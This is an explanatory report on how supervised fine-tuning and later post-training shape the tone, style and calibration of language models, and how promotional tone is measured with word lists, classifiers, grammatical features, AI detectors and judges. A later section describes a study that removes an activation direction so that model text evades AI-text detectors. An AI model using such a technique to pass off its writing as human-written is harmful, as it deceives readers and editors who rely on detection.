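# How supervised fine-tuning shapes the tone, calibration and style of language models

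## What does supervised fine-tuning do to a pretrained model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in building AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers take a language model already trained on a very large amount of text and train it further on example answers, called demonstrations, so that it answers new requests the same way. People write some of the demonstrations, and other language models now write a large share. Most developers then train the model further by other methods before releasing it.

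This later training appears to introduce some faults, although many people assume it only corrects those the model picked up from the web, such as boastful prose or unfounded certainty. In measurements on several models, the pretrained model sometimes writes more like a person than the assistant built from it, and its probabilities sometimes match its accuracy better. However, most of these measurements compare the pretrained model with the finished assistant, and SFT is only one part of the training in between. To work out which faults come from SFT, one needs to know what it does mechanically.

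### Why a pretrained model does not answer

In pretraining, a language model learns a single task, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on how to answer users is called a base model.

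To a base model a question is one more text to continue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" A list of questions is a perfectly good continuation of a question. Lambert also prints a real case. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant breeding and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of the two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the fact. They differ in shape, and in where they end. (Tülu 3 had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, so the pair illustrates later training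 as a whole and cannot be credited to SFT.)

A base model will answer a question if the preceding text makes an answer the likely continuation, for instance by including a few other questions with their answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, with GPT-3, its base model. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A suitable prompt could therefore provide part of the assistant's advantage without further training.

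### Demonstrations and the chat template

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an example answer that the model is trained to reproduce. Before training, software puts each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout that labels every message with a role. The usual roles, as Lambert describes them, are "system" for standing instructions from the developer, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. Special tokens, which ordinary text does not contain, mark where each message starts and ends. When someone uses the trained model, the software puts the conversation into the same template and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates text until it produces the closing marker, which ends the reply.

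Ettinger and colleagues added chat-formatted examples to a late phase of pretraining. When the examples included the special tokens, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, because the model had started to emit the tokens everywhere and the scoring software could no longer find its answers. When they used ordinary text for the same layout, the score was 46. They left the special tokens for SFT.

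The number of demonstrations ranges from dozens to millions. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that modern systems often use millions of examples, mixing human and synthetic ones. The conversational version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million prompts. OpenAI's guide for customers adapting one of its models to a narrow use recommends starting with 50 demonstrations.

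### The loss, and one training step

Training needs a number to reduce, called the loss. For SFT it is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the demonstrated answer, then

loss = − log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term is zero when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks. Pretraining uses the same formula, but the data and a few settings differ. In SFT, developers usually mask the prompt, so its tokens serve as context but add nothing to the loss. This trains the model to produce answers but not users' questions. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists the alternative of computing the loss on instruction and response together. SFT also takes smaller steps. Lambert cites OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo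 3, whose peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the demonstration, even if it would have written something different, but in use it has to continue from the tokens it wrote itself.

Now take a single word. A demonstration describes a town, and the next word in it is a plain adjective. At this point the model gives that plain word a probability of 0.30, gives "vibrant" 0.50, and spreads 0.20 over everything else, which the example treats as one option. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the gradient of the loss on the logits, and it is very simple: the model's prediction minus the target, where the target is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0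 for all others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. With a step of size 1, applied directly to the logits:

| | Plain word (demonstrated) | "vibrant" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the logit | −0.70 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Change to the logit | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Probability after | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

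The loss on this word falls from 1.20 to 0.57, and the plain word becomes more likely than "vibrant". The probability of "vibrant" falls because the demonstration used a different word, not because training labeled it as puffery. It falls the furthest because it started the highest. If the demonstration had used "vibrant" here, the same calculation would have raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.68.

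The fine-tuning loss rewards the model for predicting the demonstrated word and has no term for tone, truth or confidence. Training treats a demonstration that gives the wrong population for a town the same as one that gives the right population. If the demonstration states the figure without hedging, the model learns to do the same, whether or not it had good grounds for the figure beforehand. Any effect on tone or confidence, intended or not, has to come through the choice of demonstrations. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that synthetic instructions mentioning a date cutoff were associated with models that invented cutoff dates and opened their answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers filtered those instructions out for two of the model sizes.

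Real training differs from the table because it changes parameters that the model uses for every prediction, so a step on one town description also affects predictions for other texts. Ren tracked these effects in models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples and probing 500 of them with 14 kinds of related response. The demonstrated answer grew more probable throughout. Rephrasings of it grew more probable at first, then less probable as repeated passes over the data concentrated probability on the exact wording. The experiment used only SFT, so no later training stage can explain the result. It suggests that a modest amount of SFT teaches something like a manner of answering, and that further passes over the same examples teach their exact wording.

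### Where SFT sits in the sequence

InstructGPT set the pattern that most later recipes vary. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts).
2. Collect human rankings of the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and train a reward model on them, which scores any answer by how much people would be expected to like it.
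3. Use reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts to raise the score of the model's own answers.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Preference training is the part that uses comparisons between answers, either through a reward model or by adjusting the model directly on the pairs, as in the widely used method DPO (direct preference optimization). A comparison marks one answer as worse than another, whereas the demonstrations used in SFT each show a single answer and don't include any information about the alternatives.

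Olmo 3 is a good guide to current practice because its developers published the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage. The conversational version goes through SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics, code and general chat. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, the model scored 82 after SFT, 82 after DPO and 86 at the end. On AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model and the score is corrected for length, it scored 22 after SFT, 43 after DPO and 41 at the end. The model therefore followed explicit instructions almost as well after SFT as it did at the end, while its AlpacaEval score nearly doubled during DPO.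 AlpacaEval measures more than style, but the increase is consistent with Lambert's view that SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and that preference training does most to shape style.

This report therefore distinguishes three terms. The *base model* has had no post-training. An *SFT checkpoint* is the model saved after SFT and before the later stages. A *post-trained model* has been through every post-training stage. Only a comparison of the base model with the SFT checkpoint isolates the effect of SFT. Most developers release nothing in between the base and post-trained models, so it is far more common to compare those two, which measures the combined effect of all the stages.

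Even comparing a base model with its SFT checkpoint can mislead, because training stages vary between models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open Swiss model of that name had reinforcement learning before DPO. SFT can also occur more than once. DeepSeek R1 had one round before its main reinforcement learning and another, of about 800,000 samples, after it. Lambert describes a newer pattern in which developers give one model general SFT, train several specialist copies with more SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil the specialists into a single model. "The effect of SFT" has no obvious meaning for a model made that way. The SFT of Olmo 3's conversational version starts from a model that had already been through SFT on long reasoning traces, so comparing the resulting checkpoint with the base model shows the combined effect of two rounds.

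Researchers now have more checkpoints to study. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists stage-by-stage checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, along with a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar set for another open model.

The word "base" can also be misleading. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide uses "base model" for whatever model the customer starts from, and its example is a version of GPT-4.1, which is already an assistant. Experiments run through such a service show what demonstrations do to a post-trained model, so they provide little evidence about what SFT does to a pretrained one.

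The pretraining data of recent base models can include text written by AI assistants. In the late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data from an earlier SFT set, reasoning traces written by OpenAI models, and Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini had turned into quiz questions. They had good reason to, because a trial mix with instruction and reasoning data led to better results than one without it on every group of base-model tests. But if the Olmo 3 base model calls a town "vibrant", the habit could come from travel websites or from another company's chatbot. Nobody outside the companies that made the Llama and Mistral base models can rule out that those models were also trained on assistants' text, which is why *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean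 example of a model before training on such data.

### Tone, style and calibration

Three properties of a model's answers are easy to run together.

Tone is the attitude a text conveys towards its subject or reader. "The town holds a market on Fridays" is neutral, while "The town boasts a vibrant Friday market" is promotional if all we know is that there is a market on Fridays.

Style is the recurring choice of words, grammar, length and layout. When asked how to sleep better, one model writes a sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room, while another gives much the same advice under headings, with a numbered list and bullet points. Tone and style overlap. The word "vibrant" affects the tone of a description, and it becomes a feature of the model's style if it appears in every third description.

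Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives the populations of 100 towns, each with 90% confidence, it is well calibrated on that set if 90 are correct and overconfident if only 70 are. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated, however assured it sounds. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to a claim, not to a particular wording of it. For example, a model that splits nearly all its probability evenly between "founded in 1850" and "established in 1850" is unsure of the next word but confident about the date.

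## How are tone and style measured?

Researchers can measure calibration by checking a model's answers against the facts. Tone and style have no correct answers to check against, so researchers either count features that tend to go with them, such as certain words or grammatical constructions, or ask a person or another model to judge the text. These methods can give different results for the same text, partly because several of them were designed to detect machine writing rather than to measure tone or style.

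### Word lists and puffery classifiers

The simplest way to measure style is to check text against a list of telltale phrases. One well-known list is Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page that volunteer editors keep to help each other find undisclosed chatbot text. Its category for inflated significance includes "is a testament", "pivotal moment" and "setting the stage for", phrases that attach a minor fact to a larger story. Its category for promotional language includes "boasts a", "vibrant", "nestled" and "natural beauty". Another category, for superficial analysis, includes an article that gives the population of the Algerian town of Douéra and then adds "creating a lively community within its borders".

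A researcher can turn the page's list into a score by counting the matches per thousand words and comparing the rate with that of human text on the same subjects. This takes little effort and anyone can check it, but the list goes out of date. ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, and the editors note that the word dropped off sharply in 2025. They also find that the positive tone of newer models is subtler than GPT-4's. If a newer model uses fewer of the listed words, it may be less promotional, or it may overuse different words. The editors also warn against treating the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them can make the text harder to detect while leaving deeper faults in place. Fine-tuning carries the same risk, since a model trained to avoid every word on the list could score perfectly and still exaggerate.

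Word counts also leave out context. In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) took 550 sentences from abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Each sentence contained one of 11 adjectives that can advertise novelty, and three researchers judged whether the adjective was promotional in that sentence. Every use of "groundbreaking" was promotional, compared with 82% for "innovative" and 36% for "novel", so a program that flagged every "novel" as promotional would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

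The annotators followed written rules. An adjective that expresses no positive judgment, such as "first" in "first step", is not hype. A positive adjective counts as hype if it is hyperbolic, if the sentence would state the same facts without it, if a word like "truly" amplifies it, or if it is paired with another such adjective. In doubtful cases, the annotator considers the tone of the whole sentence. Even with these rules, the three annotators initially disagreed about 119 sentences. They settled 106 by discussion and discarded the other 13, so the dataset somewhat underrepresents ambiguous cases.

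A classifier can learn to recognize puffery from examples. Bertsch and Bethard (2021), in *Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia*, collected 284 sentences that editors had tagged as puffery and compared them with an equal number without it. When they drew the comparison sentences at random from other articles, a simple word-based classifier reached an F1 score of 0.780. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged sentences that are puffery, and recall, the share of puffery that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.) But the words it relied on most included "school", "training" and "film", because it had learned which subjects attract puffery. When the comparison sentences came from articles on similar topics, the classifier was a better measure of puffery, although F1 fell to 0.658. Its top words then included "great", "successful" and "impressive".

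Bertsch and Bethard then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on the topic-matched data. It scored 0.726 from the words alone and 0.963 when they also marked where each citation stood, because praise with a source often isn't puffery. The higher score doesn't help much in judging an assistant's answer that cites nothing. The lower score overstates how well the model would do on text with less puffery, because half of the dataset was puffery. Given that balance, its precision of 0.630 and recall of 0.853 imply that it flagged about half of the neutral sentences. In a text where 5% of sentences are puffery, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. Bertsch and Bethard warn of this over-prediction, and their Wikipedia bot lists a page only if the classifier flags more than half of 15 randomly chosen sentences.

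Whether text counts as promotional also depends on where it appears. Developers of Tone Check, a newer Wikipedia feature, write on their task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, that they need to evaluate its model separately for each wiki because the rules on biased language differ.

### Grammatical features

Stylometry measures style through features that every writer uses, mostly without noticing. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 such features for English, including past-tense verbs, adjectives placed before a noun, and nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as "establishment"). Biber defined six dimensions based on which features tend to rise and fall together. The first runs from involved language, typical of conversation, to informational language. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature frequencies.

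There is no single human frequency to aim for, because people write news differently from fiction. Linguists call such a variety of language a register. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, therefore compare models with people one register at a time. They prompt a model with the situation and topic of each human text, count the 67 features in both sets, and calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

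MMD² = average similarity between human texts + average similarity between model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

The similarity of two texts is 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If the model writes with the same spread of features as people do, the three averages nearly cancel. They never cancel exactly in a finite sample, so Nieth and colleagues also measured the distance between two sets of human texts. With 600 texts in each set, that distance rarely exceeded about 0.0025.

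All seven post-trained models they tested fell outside the human range in all five registers. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Including up to three human examples in the prompt helped in some cases but never brought a model within the human range. Rewording the prompt, which they tried only for conversation, changed the models' distances from people but not their ranking.

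This is a good measure of style and a poor one of tone. Take the earlier example of promotional tone, "The town boasts a vibrant Friday market", and compare it with two variants:

| Sentence | Matches on Wikipedia's list | Hype test | Two of Biber's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town boasts a vibrant Friday market. | 2 ("boasts a", "vibrant") | Hype | 1 adjective before a noun; average word length 4.7 letters |
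| The town has a wonderful Friday market. | 0 | Hype | 1 adjective before a noun; average word length 4.6 letters |
| The town has a small Friday market. | 0 | Not hype | 1 adjective before a noun; average word length 4.0 letters |

"Vibrant" counts as hype under the test because it expresses a positive judgment and the sentence states the same facts without it. The test doesn't cover "boasts", which is a verb. Both words are on the list, but "wonderful" is not. Biber's features distinguish "wonderful" from "small" only by length. A real analysis needs far more text, and Nieth and colleagues used about 400 tokens per sample. The result also depends on which human texts are used for comparison. If the reference set were travel brochures, promotional prose would bring a model's style closer to the human style.

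### AI detectors

An AI detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each token is, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Others compare the probabilities that different models assign to the tokens. GPTZero and Pangram, two widely used commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on human and machine text. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram is trained on human samples paired with generated ones that closely match them. This should make it harder for Pangram to rely on topic, as the first puffery classifier did, and lead it to rely more on style.

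*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, written by non-native English speakers, almost certainly without a chatbot. GPTZero and Pangram were not included. One detector based on token statistics flagged every manuscript, a RoBERTa classifier flagged 93%, and Binoculars, which compares two models, flagged almost none. After professional editors corrected the manuscripts, the share flagged by a classifier called MAGE fell from 17% to 8%, while the share flagged by LastDE+, which uses a language model's probabilities, rose from 20% to 27%. People wrote both versions, so style affected the results of both detectors.

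The commercial detectors make far fewer errors of this kind. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports few false positives for GPTZero's "AI" label, but about ten times as many when "mixed" and less confident verdicts are included. Text that a person wrote and a model polished is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%. The two also disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), and only Pangram flagged 108 of those as AI-written. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's name and version and the labels that count as positive.

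A more basic problem for research on fine-tuning is how to interpret a correct detection. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats detector scores as signs of "stylistic separability", meaning that the detector can tell two groups of text apart. Any regular difference can make this possible, even one that doesn't matter to readers. If a model always wrote "whilst" and people always wrote "while", a classifier could separate their texts perfectly. A brochure written by a person should pass as human, however effusive it is. The share of texts flagged can also miss changes in style. If a detector flags nearly everything a model writes both before and after fine-tuning, the model's style may still have changed considerably.

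### Human readers

People who often use language models for writing can detect machine text too. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine native English speakers to label articles as human-written or AI-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The five who often used models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of those five mislabeled only one of 300 articles.

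The readers' written explanations are more useful for measuring style than their verdicts. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experienced ones knew which words models overuse. Experienced readers also noticed that journalists repeat "says" where a model switches to "notes" or "explains". The panel was small, with five readers, and one of them relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. That reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a model new to the whole group. Russell and colleagues used models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

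The inexperienced readers also tended to attribute neutral prose to AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) found the same belief among 74 students in Vermont, who associated AI with a lack of opinion and emotion. Morgenstern and colleagues also collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on suspect pages between October 2024 and September 2026. About half the tags included a reason, and the reasons were nearly the opposite of the students', with editors complaining of promotional tone and text that was "too enthusiastic". Each group objected to what seemed out of place in its own setting. Readers' ratings of how AI-like a text is will therefore partly measure what those readers expected to see.

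The share of editors' reasons that named a feature of the text also fell, from about 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, as editors increasingly just linked to the list of signs or to a noticeboard. Of the 797 editors who placed tags, 66 had also edited the list. The tags are weak evidence that the list is right, because editors learned what to tag from the list. The study did not check whether the tags were correct, and three editors placed about 70% of them.

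### Language models as judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers give a language model the text and a description of what to look for. Batalo and colleagues tried this on their held-out test sentences. GPT-4o mini agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, about as often as a person who hadn't seen the guidelines. When they asked for a rating on a scale instead, agreement fell to 73%, which is what a program would get by always answering "hype". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agreed only 64% of the time, because it often labelled promotional sentences as neutral. Batalo and colleagues suspect it did this because such adjectives are so common in scientific writing. A small BERT model fine-tuned on the annotated sentences did best, at 86%. Newer judges may well do better than GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. But a change of prompt that moves the score by ten points could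 hide a real difference between two models, so a study should use one fixed prompt for everything it compares.

Judge models also favor certain styles. They tend to prefer longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length, and they often prefer text from their own model family. This is a particular problem in studies of tone, because judges have usually been through post-training too. If that training favored polished, upbeat prose, a judge asked "Which answer is better?" may reward the trait under study. A narrow question, such as whether a sentence would state the same facts without a given adjective, leaves less room for this bias.

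### What a sound comparison needs

To measure how SFT changed a model's tone, researchers must first give the models they are comparing the same prompts. Russell and colleagues, for instance, gave each model the title, subtitle, publication and target length of a human article. Base models don't reliably follow such instructions, so Nieth and colleagues left them out. Anand and colleagues instead gave base and post-trained models the opening of a human text to continue. This makes the two comparable, but the opening supplies a style to imitate, so the results may differ from what a user sees when asking a question. Anand and colleagues also filtered out broken base-model text, so their base-model scores describe only the better part of what those models write.

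Compared texts should be similar in length because a longer text has more room for listed phrases and a judge may prefer it. Anand and colleagues kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. If fine-tuning made a model wordier, discarding its longest answers hides some of that change, so it is safer to report results both with and without the restriction.

To separate the effects of the post-training stages, a researcher needs to run the same prompts through a checkpoint from each stage. Anand and colleagues compared base models only with fully post-trained ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, so their results show the combined effect of all the stages.

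A difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint doesn't show that the tone of the demonstrations caused it. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 neutral descriptions of towns and "vibrant" becomes rarer in its answers, the cause may be the neutral wording, the subject matter, the length of the descriptions or the extra training itself. To separate these, the developer can train a second copy from the same starting point, with the same prompts and settings, on answers that state the same facts at the same length but keep the original promotional tone. The difference between the two copies is the effect of the tone. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show how much copies differ by chance. Nieth and colleagues use the distance between two sets of human texts in a similar way.

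## Does the promotional tone come from pretraining or from later training?

When an assistant calls an ordinary town "vibrant", it may have picked up the habit in pretraining, because the web is full of marketing copy and a base model learns to predict that text. The habit may instead come from post-training, in which demonstrations and preference comparisons favor a polished, upbeat voice.

If marketing copy in the pretraining data causes the promotional tone, a base model should praise towns about as often as web pages about towns do, and post-training should change this little. If post-training causes it, the assistant should praise towns more often than the base model does. Both explanations could be partly right, because post-training may make a tone the model learned from brochures more common.

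The evidence mostly suggests that the style readers recognize as AI writing comes from post-training, but these studies measured features of style other than praise.

### Marketing copy in pretraining data

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed duplicates and obvious junk. They then sorted the text by format, using a small classifier trained to copy a large Llama model's labels. Product pages made up 11.5% of the text, and news and announcements from organizations, such as press releases, made up another 3.4%. Together that is about 15%, compared with 3.6% for "knowledge articles", which are objective, neutral pages like Wikipedia's. The 15% doesn't include all marketing, because organizations' "about" pages and advertisements have their own categories.

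The classifier labels whole pages, so these figures are weak evidence of how many sentences are promotional. A product page can be mostly dimensions and prices, and a personal blog (the most common format, at 22.9%) can contain effusive praise for a hotel.

Developers often filter web text further before training on it. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which keeps pages with high educational value, reduced product pages to 4.1% of the corpus and raised knowledge articles to 15.2%. Another filter, DCLM-fasttext, selects pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and it reduced product pages to 2.8%. It may therefore favor pages that read like an assistant's answers, and a base model trained on those pages could acquire some of that style before post-training. Wettig and colleagues tested how such filters affect scores on question-answering benchmarks but did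 not test how they affect tone.

Even an exact figure for the share of marketing copy in the pretraining data wouldn't settle the question, because a base model predicts each word from the text so far. After the opening of an encyclopedia article, the likely continuation is more encyclopedia text. Anyone who attributes the promotional tone to pretraining therefore has to explain why an assistant would use it in reply to a neutral question. Perhaps tourist boards and estate agents write most of the web's pages about small towns, which would make praise the likely continuation for that subject. The share of marketing copy in the whole corpus can't confirm or rule that out.

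### Continuing the same openings

Anand and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each of scientific abstracts, news articles, college essays, short stories and opinion pieces. Nearly all the texts predate ChatGPT. The researchers kept only continuations close to the original in length, then compared them with each other and with what the human author wrote next.

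Their first measure was overlap with a corpus of about 600 billion tokens, mostly from before 2023. Starting from each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words that also appears somewhere in the corpus, then averaged the lengths of these runs:

| Average matching run, in words | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
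| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The human figures are inflated because the corpus includes some of the collections that the openings came from. The comparison between the two kinds of model is more informative, and base models shared longer runs with the corpus in all five domains. Longer runs don't necessarily mean more natural prose, since a model can also produce them by repeating stock phrases.

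The difference was much larger on the second measure, the share of continuations that AI detectors flagged. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, did not show this pattern, but it also wrongly flagged more human text.

Part of this difference comes from the prompts. The base models received the opening as plain text, while the post-trained models received it in a chat message that asked, for example, for a news article on a given subject beginning with those words. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain text, the post-trained version still had a higher detection rate, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. Post-training therefore changed how these models write even without a chat message, although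 the difference for Qwen was only about a third of the average difference in the main experiment.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* provides separate evidence that the prompt brings out an assistant's style. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt.

The low detection rate for base models does not show that they avoid promotional prose, because a detector can classify an effusive brochure as human-written. The experiment was also unlikely to elicit such prose, because a model imitating the opening of a scientific abstract has little reason to praise a town.

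### Grammar

The same benchmark gave models the first 500 words of a text and compared their continuations with the human author's on Biber's six dimensions. It then divided each difference by the normal variation between the two halves of a human text. By this measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human English of the models tested. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as two halves of the same human text differ from each other. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, particularly on the dimension that measures explicit reference, which is how far prose spells out what it refers to instead of relying on the reader to know the situation. Nearly all the other models were too explicit on this dimension.

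The result may not extend to other languages. In Czech, davinci-002 and the Llama models could not produce usable text. The nearest substitute for a base model was GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that continues text, and it was about as far from human writing as the chat version. That model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the Czech comparison provides little evidence about base models.

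*Do LLMs write like humans?*, by Reinhart and colleagues (summarized in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, 2025), used a similar design with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several Llama models. The post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often. The two GPT-4o models used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. The Llama base models were again closer to human writing than their post-trained versions.

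Participial clauses are the grammatical feature here with the clearest link to puffery. Examples include "setting the stage for" and the phrase about Douéra on Wikipedia's list, "creating a lively community within its borders". Such a clause lets a writer attach a large claim to a small fact without starting a new sentence. But it can also be neutral. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found the construction more often in models' news writing than in the *New York Times*, and one of their examples describes a plane crash "killing all on board". Counting participial clauses therefore doesn't distinguish puffery from neutral description.

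Gude and colleagues also compared older base models from three families (LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon) with newer post-trained models, and found that the newer ones used fewer names, dates and measurements and more modifiers. This could plausibly lead to promotional prose, since a model that leaves out the specific facts about a town has little left to write besides general praise. But the comparison can't show that post-training is the cause, because the two groups consist of different models with different prompts, and only the newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist.

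Several of these comparisons use pairs of models that differ only in post-training, so they show that post-training as a whole moves English prose away from human patterns. They can't isolate the effect of SFT because none includes a checkpoint between the base and post-trained models.

### Removing one direction from the activations

Anand and colleagues also looked for the cause of the style inside the models. As a model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. They averaged these numbers over text from a post-trained model, did the same for its base model, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, along which the two models differ. They then had the post-trained model write again while removing that direction from its residual stream, x, at every step:

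new x = x − (x · v) v

Here v has length 1. If x were just (3, 2) and v were (1, 0), the formula would leave (0, 2). Everything the model computes along other directions stays the same, and the method requires no retraining.

Each layer yields a candidate direction. The chosen direction was the one whose removal most reduced Pangram's detection rate on 25 sample texts. On 500 other texts, removing it lowered the rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of the 11 models. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 100% to 2%. In a separate check on four models, removing random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. For the same four models, removing the chosen direction also lowered the detection rate of GPTZero, which was not used to choose it, by 44 to 72 points.

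The removed direction affects quality as well as style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the altered models about three-quarters of a point lower on five-point scales for fluency and relevance, though still above the base models. Many passages became plainer, but one essay from Llama 3.1 contained "the way we get these things, that's change". Some texts may therefore have passed as human because they were worse. Lower quality probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since removing only a quarter of the direction reduced detection considerably.

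The method barely worked on three models, lowering detection by 10 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and by 6 for both Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B. The last two have public checkpoints for each training stage, so Anand and colleagues repeated the test on those checkpoints. At Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, removal reduced Pangram's detection rate by 51 points for essays, 56 for stories and 59 for scientific abstracts. After DPO and after reinforcement learning, removal made almost no difference in those domains.

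These figures also show that Pangram flagged at least half of the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint's essays, stories and abstracts, since a rate can't fall by 51 points unless it starts at 51% or more. The average for base models was 9.2%. SFT was therefore probably enough to give Tülu 3 a recognizable AI style, although the difference in prompts may account for part of the gap.

The contribution of the later stages is less clear. Removal may have stopped working because DPO spread the style over many directions, so its failure doesn't show that DPO contributed little. Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces the most stable part of the style, but the pattern appears only in Tülu 3. At Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint, removal increased detection in four of the five domains.

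### The origin of overused words

Individual words are easier to trace than a style. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 14.4 times per million in 2024. Juzek and Ward listed 50 words whose use had risen sharply without an obvious reason, such as a new disease, and kept the 21 that GPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts. Those 21 include "intricate", "showcasing" and "boasts", the last of which is also on Wikipedia's list of promotional language.

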